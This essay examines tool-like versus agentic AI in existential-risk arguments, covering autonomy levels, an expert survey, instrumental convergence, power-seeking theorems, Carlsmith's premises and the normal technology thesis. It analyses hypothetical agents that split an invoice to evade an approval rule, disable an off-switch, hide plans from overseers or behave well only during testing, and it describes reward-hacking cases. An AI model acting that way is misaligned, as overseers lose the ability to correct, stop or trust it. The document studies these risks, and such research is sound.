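# Tool-like AI and independently acting AI in arguments about existential risk

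## What separates a tool from an agent, and the two arguments built on the difference

Tool-like AI and independently acting AI differ in who makes the decisions between a request and its result. A tool-like AI produces an output or takes a step when a person asks, then leaves the next decision to that person, as when a chatbot drafts a letter and stops. An independently acting AI, or AI agent, chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person deciding each one. It might write the letter, find the address, send the letter, read the reply and book the meeting. These are two ends of a range, and the same underlying model can operate at either end.

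The distinction has become important in the debate about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Some people who think AI poses such a risk argue that it differs in kind from earlier technology because it can act without anyone directing it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made this argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, as The Christian Post reports. He said that a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or kill someone, whereas AI is a knife that can decide for itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, had already objected to an earlier version of the remark. She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on what it does. She argues that machines currently cannot do this, so AI remains an instrument for people's purposes.

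Part of the trouble is that AI research has no standard definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows this by comparing several definitions. OpenAI's covers systems that independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf. Anthropic's covers systems in which a language model directs its own processes and its own use of software tools. Both definitions concern how a system pursues a goal, and neither requires the system to choose its own goals, which is the part of Harari's image that frightens people.

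### One task at five levels of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment, and the car industry has its own levels for self-driving. For AI, a scale by Morris and colleagues runs from "AI as a tool" to "AI as an agent", with consultant, collaborator and expert in between. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name each level after the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with a research request. Paying a firm's invoices is also a useful example because mistakes cost money.

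| Level and user's role | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the steps | Who approves them | Who can stop the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The firm | The clerk; the AI reads an invoice or suggests a payment | The clerk, every time | The clerk, by making no further request |
| 2. Collaborator | The firm | The clerk and the AI, who draft a plan and divide the invoices | The clerk, who can edit the plan | The clerk, who can take over the AI's share at any time |
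| 3. Consultant | The firm | The AI, which asks the clerk about the plan and about doubtful suppliers | The clerk, by commenting on the plan | The clerk, who can pause the AI but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | The firm | The AI | The clerk, only in cases the firm listed beforehand, such as payments above £10,000 | The clerk, by refusing those payments |
| 5. Observer | The firm | The AI | Nobody | The firm, with an emergency off-switch |

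The second column is the same at every level. Even at level 5, where the clerk can only read the activity logs, the agent pays invoices because the firm wanted its invoices paid. The scale measures how far people have withdrawn from choosing and checking steps, not whether a system has aims that nobody gave it. One complication is that Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI. A level 1 payment program could take its orders from a level 5 purchasing agent, and it would then look like an obedient tool even though no person was involved in the payment.

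They also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable model is at level 1 if its developers make it ask before each action, and a crude one can run at level 5 on a simple job. A high level of autonomy also doesn't imply wide powers. A program that runs all day unsupervised but can only call a calculator is highly autonomous, yet it can do very little. By the same reasoning, a level 5 agent with £50 to spend is less worrying than a level 4 agent with access to the firm's entire treasury.

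Levels 4 and 5 may also differ less than they appear to. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers lose interest and click through whatever appears, and they point out that if two agents can reach the same result and differ only in that one needs an easy approval, their risks are similar.

### Three meanings of "without human direction"

People who say that AI acts without human direction may mean any of three things.

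The weakest is unsupervised action, an action that no person approved in advance. The level 4 agent pays four hundred small invoices overnight without anyone looking at them, but every payment is within the firm's limits and serves the firm's purpose.

An action is unauthorised when it goes outside the limits or instructions the AI received. Suppose the firm tells the agent to clear the queue by Friday and to seek approval for anything above £10,000. An invoice for £24,000 arrives on Thursday night, and the agent pays it in three parts of £8,000. This defeats the purpose of the approval rule, although the agent did it to meet the goal the firm gave it. The unauthorised action would still count as supervised if the firm required the clerk to confirm every payment and the clerk clicked "approve" three times without reading.

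A system's own goals are aims that steer its behaviour although no developer or user set them. For example, training might leave the agent with a tendency to keep itself running, so that it pays the company that hosts it before any other supplier. Each payment would follow the rules, so an auditor checking for breaches would find none, which makes this third case the hardest to detect from outside.

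AI risks are usually classified by cause, which is a separate question from these meanings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which the system pursues something other than what people intended, and adds systemic risks, which no single actor intends. If a fraudster uses the payment agent to drain a company's funds, that is misuse, even if the agent acts unsupervised for weeks, because it is doing what its user wants. Severe harm from misuse requires little autonomy, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) observes, so an argument about agents can cover at most part of the danger.

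### The two arguments

The first argument concludes that the past is a poor guide:

1. Past technologies had effects only through the people who used them.
2. AI agents can have effects without a person directing them.
3. The history of technology adoption records how people took up things of the first kind.
4. So that history says little about the dangers of AI agents.

Premise 2 appears in academic writing in much the same form. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists AI's ability to make decisions, and the fact that agentic systems already act without human intervention, among the features likely to make AI transformative. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens defends the last step by arguing that slow uptake by institutions reflects the institutions and tells us little about what they are adopting. On this view, electricity may be the wrong reference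 class, meaning the wrong group of past cases on which to base expectations.

The argument depends on what "directing" means, and the meaning tends to shift between the first premise and the second. If it means supervising, premise 2 is plainly true but premise 1 is false, since a thermostat lights the boiler while the household is asleep and a landmine can kill decades after it was laid. If it means supplying the goal, premise 1 seems true, because landmines have no aims, but premise 2 becomes a disputed claim about what AI systems are or will become. Authorising fits neither case neatly and falls somewhere between them. Old machines did things their owners never wanted, but a boiler that bursts has not found a way round a rule, as the agent in the split-invoice example has.

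So a sound version of the argument has to use one meaning throughout. For most extinction scenarios, that meaning would have to be unauthorised action, probably together with goals of the system's own, because those scenarios involve a loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system. But unsupervised action would be enough for the slower path that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, in which people delegate one consequential decision after another until they have no realistic way of taking them back.

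There is another reason to distrust the historical record. Grey and Segerie note that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens. The record therefore includes only technologies that humanity survived, which would be just as true if AI were a tool.

The second argument puts people back in charge:

1. AI has effects only where people deploy it and give it access to something.
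2. People can change both the deployment and the access.
3. So human use determines AI's impact.

A similar idea underlies the normal technology thesis, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that society should understand and govern AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

Premise 1 is compatible with unsupervised action. The level 5 payment agent acts unsupervised, but somebody installed it and gave it the bank login. The premise fails only if an agent takes one particular kind of unauthorised action, obtaining access that nobody granted. Premise 2 requires more. People must notice the problem in time, those who notice must have the power to act, and the system must not work against the change. A system's own goals matter to this last requirement, because a system with an aim of its own might have an instrumental reason to stay switched on, meaning a reason that would hold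 for many different aims.

Even if both premises are granted, the conclusion is stronger than they justify. They show that human deployment is necessary for any effect, but not that it determines what the effect will be. Somebody has to light the campfire that burns down a forest, but the wind and dry grass strongly affect how many hectares burn. A defender could retreat to the claim that human choices remain the best place to intervene, which seems much easier to support.

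The two arguments have more in common than their slogans suggest. Someone who holds the second can accept that agents pay invoices all night with nobody watching. The remaining dispute is whether AI systems will go past their limits in ways that people cannot undo, and whether the systems would do so because of aims of their own.

### Whether experts divide this way

The most direct evidence is a survey by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience or publications and received 111 responses; 87 respondents reached the last third of the questionnaire. Most of the people he approached had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, who account for most of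 the safety researchers in the sample. To write the survey's statements, he had a language model extract the objections from 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI researchers, then reworded the nine most common.

Five of the nine bear on tools and agents. The right-hand columns give average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
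|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

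Experts who agreed with any one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and to want human-surpassing AI sooner. Those who agreed with one of the last two statements also tended to agree with the other. Field concludes that experts hold one of two world views, "AI as a controllable tool" or "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

That is a stronger reading than the numbers require. His map of linked beliefs includes correlations from 0.25 upwards, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Correlated answers also don't establish that there are two camps, since they would also appear if opinion varied along a single scale with most people near the middle. The academics' averages on the first three statements, all close to 3, fit that picture rather well.

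The professions are close together on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but much further apart on whether one can always turn the system off. If that held up in a larger sample, it would suggest that they disagree more about control than about goals. It may not hold up, because there were probably only seven safety researchers, given that their averages are all multiples of one-seventh.

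Field also asked how well respondents knew AI safety terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. He found that 63% had never heard the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (His abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which contradicts his results.) Of those familiar with the term, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap was wider for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for keeping control of systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew that term, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

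Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research, but his data can't establish this. Reading the safety literature may make people worry, but worried people may also be more likely to read it, and a job in AI safety would lead people both to worry and to learn the terms. The groups are also small. Roughly 20 to 25 people knew each term, so the 15% is three or four people, and a gap of 12 points, as on the tools question, could easily be chance. The gap on switching off is harder to dismiss, though the safety researchers must account for much of it, since the seven of them averaged 1.29 and none can have agreed. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced AI or other powerful technologies, and found no clear change of opinion afterwards. This doesn't support his explanation either, though a reading of under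 five minutes is a weak test.

Field concedes that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer the email, and people with firm views of either kind would make the beliefs look more strongly correlated than they are among experts in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at Harvard, shows how much the choice of audience can change a result. The median attendee put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%, while AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Self-selection explains only part of the gap, since the wording differed slightly and more than two years of AI progress lay between the surveys.

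No later survey seems to have put Field's statements to experts again. The nearest in size and date, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of risk. Their concerns varied widely, and only 26.8% placed the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, in their top three. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) addresses the question more closely. It used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk, and found that optimists and pessimists disagree about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, argues that every technological breakthrough in history has led to countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that an existential failure allows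 no second attempt. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts either, but this is recognisably the dispute over whether history is a guide.

Field's statements are about what future AIs will be, and they treat agency as a property that a system has or lacks. Timaite and Castelle reject that assumption on sociological grounds in *Agents without Agency* (2025). They argue that agency belongs to relations among people and machines, and that a system counts as an agent when others treat it as one and hold it to account. They add that talk of "agents" is convenient for companies because when the software makes a mistake, such as paying the wrong supplier, an opaque model can be blamed instead of the people who built and sold it.

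## Theory: why pursuing goals might make AI dangerous

However one defines an agent, one can ask what a system would do if it chose its actions by how well they served some goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro worked through this question in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took it up in 2012. Both arrived at instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with different goals would tend to share certain sub-goals, or instrumental goals. Most of Field's respondents had at best heard of this idea. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists the instrumental goals that Bostrom identified, following Omohundro: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources.

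### From a goal to resources, survival and concealment

Suppose the firm from the invoice example tells its agent to pay as many of 400 invoices as possible by Friday. The agent has a model of the firm that includes the clerk, the servers and the agent's own off-switch. It picks whichever plan it predicts will get the most invoices paid.

A second server would speed up the work, so a plan that starts by getting one scores higher than a plan that doesn't. The same is true of money, passwords or influence over the staff, wherever these would help.

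Now suppose the agent estimates a 20% chance that the clerk will switch it off on Wednesday, after it has paid 200 invoices. If it leaves the switch alone, it will pay 360 on average (0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 200). If it disables the switch, it can expect to pay all 400. The agent has a reason to disable the switch even if it has no fear of death, because the switch lowers the expected number of payments, just as a slow server does.

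If an agent predicts that the clerk would try to switch it off on learning of its plan, it has a reason to hide the plan from her, because a plan that includes telling her scores worse than one that doesn't. An agent could have a similar reason to behave well during testing if good behaviour gets it access to the bank account.

The example gets its result by leaving out other considerations that might affect the agent's choice. If tampering with the switch counted against the agent as heavily as 50 unpaid invoices, leaving the switch alone would score higher, 360 to 350. Much of the dispute about instrumental convergence is about whether real systems would have opposing considerations like this one, and whether those would be strong enough.

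Carlsmith thinks these incentives separate AI from other dangerous technology. A capable agent with a problematic goal might try to defeat the people containing it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but has no such aim. He allows that pathogens and computer viruses come closer, since selection or design has made them good at spreading, though they don't plan. People learned to manage earlier accidents without facing an intelligent opponent, which seems a better reason to doubt that the historical record is a good guide to AI than the mere fact that AI acts unsupervised.

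A system that only answers questions seems to have none of these incentives. For example, a program that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous gains nothing by staying on or collecting resources, because nothing that happens after it gives a label makes that label more or less correct. *Godseed* (Özkural, 2014) argues on these grounds that a question-answering machine is wholly passive and has no will of its own, however intelligent it is.

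Carlsmith only partly agrees. He thinks some systems that can do nothing but answer questions still count as agents, because getting a hard answer right may involve planning what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. But a program that writes an excellent business plan on request counts as an agent only if it chooses its words in order to bring something about. By this test, we can learn little about whether a system is an agent from the fact that people use it through a chat window.

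### Counting goals

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise part of this reasoning mathematically. To illustrate, suppose an agent can end up in one of four states. In one it is off, and in the other three it is on and spends its time proving theorems, making steel or tending a garden. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, and each state is equally likely to be its favourite, then three of its four possible goals favour staying on, although none of them is about survival.

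The agent also has more power, as Turner and colleagues define it, while it stays on. They measure the power of a position roughly by the value of the best future the agent can reach from it, averaged over the rewards the agent might have. If the value of each end state is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state is worth 1/2 on average, and the best of the three other states is worth 3/4.

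The actual theorem, which Thorstad (2026) sets out and then criticises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more general. Turner and colleagues assume an agent that acts optimally in a world with a finite number of states. Its reward depends on its current state, and it discounts later rewards at a fixed rate. They compare two positions, where the first offers at least as many options as the second. More exactly, every pattern of future states available from the second must match a pattern available from the first once some states have swapped labels.

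They start from any beliefs about what the agent's rewards might be (over finitely many possibilities), without assuming that all goals are equally likely, and consider every way of reshuffling those rewards among the states. They prove that, at any discount rate, the first position has more power than the second under at least as many reshufflings as the reverse. A companion theorem covers two actions that lead into separate regions the agent can't enter any other way. If the first action's region contains a relabelled copy of the second's, the first action is more likely to be optimal under at least as many reshufflings as the reverse.

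In the four-state case, suppose the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them. In 18 of these, the highest reward falls on a state that requires staying on, and in the other 6 it falls on the off state. In cases like this, permanent shutdown is best under only a minority of assignments because the off state leads only to itself.

The proof does not involve people or show that a catastrophe would follow. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad points out that they give little argument for this.

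### What the count leaves open

Thorstad objects that counting reshufflings is little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave. If an agent's reward for shutting down is the 3, it shuts down, even though 18 other arrangements would have kept it running.

The count would matter if training were like drawing one of the 24 arrangements at random, but it presumably isn't. Suppose developers achieve a 97% probability that the agent's favourite state is being shut down, with 1% for each of the other three states. Then there is only a 3% chance that the agent favours staying on. The theorem still applies, but it shows only that most rearrangements of those probabilities would have made staying on more likely. That gives no cause for concern to developers who have already made shutdown the likely favourite.

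Thorstad thinks the theorem is most naturally read as saying that an agent willing to shut down is so by luck, because slightly different training could easily have made it unwilling. A defender can reply that few possible goals are safe, so developers must deliberately aim for those. That seems right, but the danger then depends on how well developers can do this, which the theorem doesn't address.

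The result also depends on which states the modeller includes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep, and from which it can never return. In the four-state case, replacing the off state with nine dream states would make twelve end states in all. If each were equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent would prefer to leave the world for good under three quarters of possible goals.

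If that is a real prediction, developers have an easy way to prevent power-seeking. It's more natural to say that no sensible agent would value nine ways of counting sheep as nine separate outcomes. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents would value, which weakens the original argument from counting states too.

An agent that tends to keep its options open also need not try to take over. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow likewise finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. But Gallow argues that disempowering humanity could close options off, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He adds that an agent can prefer to keep an option without preferring to make it as secure as possible. The payment agent might choose to stay on, other things being equal, and still do nothing about a small chance that the clerk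 will press the switch.

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would need in order to test the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. They take no side on the claim itself. The model would need outcomes that represent extinction and an agent able to take apart almost anything in its surroundings. The agent would also need at least one way around its restrictions, such as copying itself or tampering with controls that are themselves part of the world. For a rigorous result, experts would have to be able to work out the best strategy for each goal. Each requirement makes the model more complicated, so the three researchers suspect that current methods may be unable to reveal the danger even if it is real. If so, the lack of a proof would not be evidence of safety.

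### Carlsmith's premises and probabilities

Carlsmith's report, which he wrote while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, doesn't depend on the theorem. It also does without an assumption common in other versions of the argument. The account that Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct includes a step in which AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Carlsmith asks for less. His argument concerns systems that meet three conditions:

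- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people.

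The Go program AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the board, so it fails the third condition. Carlsmith calls a system that meets all three an APS system.

Carlsmith gives six premises about what will happen by 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. Good Judgment, a forecasting organisation, later asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, to estimate probabilities for the same premises. Carlsmith published their May 2023 estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

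| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | His running total | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% | 25% |
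| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%.

Someone who expects AI to remain a tool would object to premise 2. Lowering its probability from 80% to 40%, with nothing else changed, reduces the total from 5.1% to 2.6%. At 20% the total is 1.3%, and at 10% it is 0.6%. Because the total is a product, it falls in proportion to premise 2's probability, so a strong case that people will make do with tools would remove most of the risk that Carlsmith calculates.

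Making that case is harder than it looks, because Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest tables happen to be flammable, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables. Similarly, firms that want only the work done might still end up with planning agents, because training such agents is the cheapest method or because planning emerges in any sufficiently sophisticated system. The six premises also don't cover every route to disaster. Carlsmith notes that someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive.

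Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that AI could be as useful without being an agent. A collection of specialised programs might do a chief executive's planning, with one proposing plans, another predicting earnings and a third checking legality. People could perform some of the steps. Carlsmith replies that such a collection can amount to an agent even if no single part is one, and that competition would put pressure on slow human steps. But he admits that people have often been wrong about which human abilities a machine needs for a task, and says he would take substantial comfort from learning that agents aren't uniquely useful.

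The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that the incentives would exist. Their main disagreement with him is over premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith gives a 26% chance that both hold, assuming the first three do, while the superforecasters' figures imply 1.25%, about a twentieth as much. These forecasts suggest that someone can expect people to build powerful agents and still expect the failures to remain limited. Premise 6 also accounts for some of the difference, but Carlsmith regards it as largely an ethical question.

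Multiplying the superforecasters' figures gives about 0.2%, but they directly estimated the overall risk at 1%. They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence by 2200, assuming such AI exists by 2070. Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much and their record on such distant questions is less proven.

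Carlsmith's 5% is a rough estimate. When he put pessimistic and optimistic values into his premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the structure of the argument may bias estimates downwards, because Carlsmith considers how catastrophe would come about rather than how humanity would reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely.

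More recent estimates are no more certain. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of doom at 10% to 20% but says that anyone offering such a number is making a wild guess.

Carlsmith's argument has aged better than his description of existing systems. In 2021 he described them as some combination of non-planning and strategically unaware. Companies now sell agents, which makes premise 2 look stronger than it did then. The later premises don't seem to have gained the same support. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems can't cause a loss of control.

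### Useful is not the same as worth any price

Thorstad's broader criticism applies to Carlsmith's premises as well as to Turner's theorem. He separates three claims that writers often treat as one. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue power. The third, which the argument for catastrophe requires, is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

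Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The payment agent lacks these competing concerns.

Carlsmith replies to this kind of comparison with people that most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque, even though most don't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company. He attributes human restraint partly to ethics, but also to laws and to living among others of roughly equal ability. Without those outside checks, more people might seek power than do now. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun have objected that human ambition is a product of evolution, which AI didn't go through. Carlsmith answers that his argument is based on the usefulness of power, not on human nature.

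These replies support the second claim better than the third. Whether an agent would go as far as disempowering humanity depends on how much weight it gives to other things, which depends on how badly training misses its target. A small miss is almost certain but may not matter. Thorstad gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea.

The known failures are mostly in simple systems. In one, developers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that language models are much less likely to make such mistakes, because they understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible,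 then asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is weak evidence about what a model would do. Carlsmith had already distinguished understanding an objective from pursuing it, and a system that understood people well could use that knowledge to obtain something else. Controlled experiments in which models can act provide more direct evidence. But Thorstad's objection undermines one simple argument for the conclusion, since a capable model probably won't cause a disaster merely by taking a sentence too literally.

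### Goals, habits and passive intelligence

It may be misleading to say that a trained neural network has goals. Thorstad mentions, but does not pursue, the philosopher Adam Bales' doubt that artificial agents are well described as having goals and optimising for them. A model might act like a careful accountant in one conversation and a reckless trader in the next. It would then have no lasting aim worth gathering resources for.

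Under Carlsmith's definition, a system only has to behave enough like a planner for others to predict its actions by treating it as one. Its objectives don't have to be simple, explicit or constant across circumstances, and it doesn't have to plan all the time.

He also sketches a version of the argument that does not rely on goals. If a system reliably brings about some result in a wide range of conditions, and seeking power would bring about the same result in new conditions, then we might expect it to seek power there. He admits that this is less convincing if training has also penalised power-seeking wherever anyone could observe it. The remaining worry is that the system might seek power in situations where nobody could observe it.

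Unstable aims would weaken the argument, and the shorter they last, the more they would weaken it. An agent whose objective lasts an hour has little reason to build up influence that would be useful next year, though it could still do harm within the hour. Carlsmith thinks short-term objectives might well reduce the risk. But he worries that people will want AI to run factories and manage long research projects, and that training on long tasks may produce long-term objectives whether or not developers want them.

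Özkural's claim about passive intelligence is easiest to defend as a claim about what is possible. A system can be very good at answering questions without acting on the world, and he is right that Omohundro's analysis doesn't apply to every design. But he concedes that open-ended, selfish goals can be harmful in fully autonomous agents, and his simplest solution is to avoid autonomy. This leaves the inference from goals to danger intact and avoids building the systems it applies to. Several researchers have proposed AI without agency for that reason. Carlsmith's second premise addresses whether firms would settle for it.

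### Whether the system needs goals of its own

The argument requires more than unsupervised action. An agent that pays invoices overnight within its limits acquires no power that the firm didn't give it. Carlsmith's third and fourth premises concern power-seeking that designers did not intend. This is slightly wider than unauthorised action, because an agent could, without breaking any rule, make a firm so dependent on it that nobody dared to turn it off.

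It is less obvious that the system must have goals of its own. In computer scientist Stuart Russell's cancer example, a person supplies the goal, and the AI induces tumours in everyone alive because that is the quickest way to run the trials. Swoboda and colleagues compare such cases to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Nobody set the sub-goals in these stories, such as staying switched on and acquiring laboratories, but they exist only as means to something a person did ask for.

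A badly specified human instruction is therefore enough to create the incentive. A catastrophe also requires a capable system that can get around its restrictions and gives too little weight to everything the instruction left out, and people who fail to correct the problem in time. Thorstad's point about understanding applies to the weight given to these omissions, because a system that understood what a request for a cancer cure means, and acted on that understanding, would not follow the instruction to absurd lengths.

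Carlsmith therefore places the core difficulty in how AI systems are trained rather than in literal-mindedness. Much of modern training searches for systems that perform well without directly choosing what they aim at. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, a system may learn to look for green arrows, and in a new maze where the arrow is somewhere else, it will go to the arrow instead of the exit. Here the goal is the system's own. Other cases are harder to classify. When people judged whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object, it learned to position itself so that it appeared to be grasping. The developers supplied the reward but did not set that aim.

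A defender of the argument can therefore assume either that a person gives the AI system its goal or that the system learns the goal in training. The first assumption avoids the claim that training gives AI systems hidden aims, but the defender must then explain why a highly capable system would follow the letter of an instruction against its plain meaning. The second avoids that problem but requires the disputed claim that learned goals will last and will differ enough from what people want to be dangerous.

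If a human-supplied goal can be enough, then history offers more relevant examples than the argument about agents and tools implies. Carlsmith himself mentions people who bred cobras because a scheme paid for dead ones, and railway builders who laid unnecessary track because they were paid by the mile. These human agents exploited badly chosen targets without any new technology, but they were no cleverer than the officials who paid them, and the officials could stop paying.

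## Theory: the case that human use decides the outcome

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI, including the ability to stop it, even once it is far more capable than it is now. They set out this view, the normal technology thesis, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor.

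### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor describe current AI as a tool and predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future. They expect its large economic and social effects to take decades to arrive. They also recommend that people treat AI as a tool and keep control of it, which they think requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

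Someone could accept one of these claims without the others. For instance, a person who expects AI to escape human control has even more reason to want people to keep control of it. Combining the claims makes the thesis harder to test. If a company lets an AI system escape its control, a critic can count that as evidence against the prediction, but a defender can reply that the company ignored the recommendation.

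In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarise their reasoning as a long causal chain between AI's capabilities and its effects on society. Researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. For example, a better language model does not pay a firm's invoices until someone connects it to a bank, the firm buys the resulting product and the firm's auditors accept it. Each of these people can refuse or set conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want society to concentrate on deployment and worry less about how fast the models improve.

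This argument doesn't require AI progress to stall. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They found it strange that interest in their thesis surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, because they thought neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence about whether the thesis was true. How long it takes to get from invention to widespread use is a separate dispute about the history of adoption.

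They also call the core of the thesis a very weak claim, which many readers find almost tautological. That claim is hard to deny, since nobody thinks a model affects the world without some connection to it. The controversial part is the inference that people will keep enough control over those connections to prevent a catastrophe.

### Power, and limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor think a single scale of intelligence for ranking animals, people and future machines is ill-defined, though writers who fear superintelligence often use one. They think power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more. People have changed little biologically since prehistory, but better knowledge and tools now let them alter the planet's climate. On this view AI is one more tool that adds to human power, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. Narayanan and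 Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent.

They accept that machines beat people where speed decides the result, as in chess, but they think few real tasks are like that. In a nuclear reactor, for example, narrow automated systems handle whatever needs a fast response while people run the plant.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, perhaps aided by simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion doesn't cover changing a person's opinion when that person loses nothing by it. Narayanan and Kapoor also give little weight to an experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. These two predictions are the part of the thesis that experiments could most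 easily refute.

The comparison also assumes that the AI on the human side is really helping. Suppose the firm's auditor uses an AI assistant to check the payment agent. She can keep up with the agent only if the assistant reports its findings honestly. If both run on the same flawed model, making that model more capable makes the agent harder to check without making the assistant more trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using simpler, more reliable systems to oversee the capable ones. That would avoid a shared flaw, but it would work only if the simpler system can understand what the capable one is doing.

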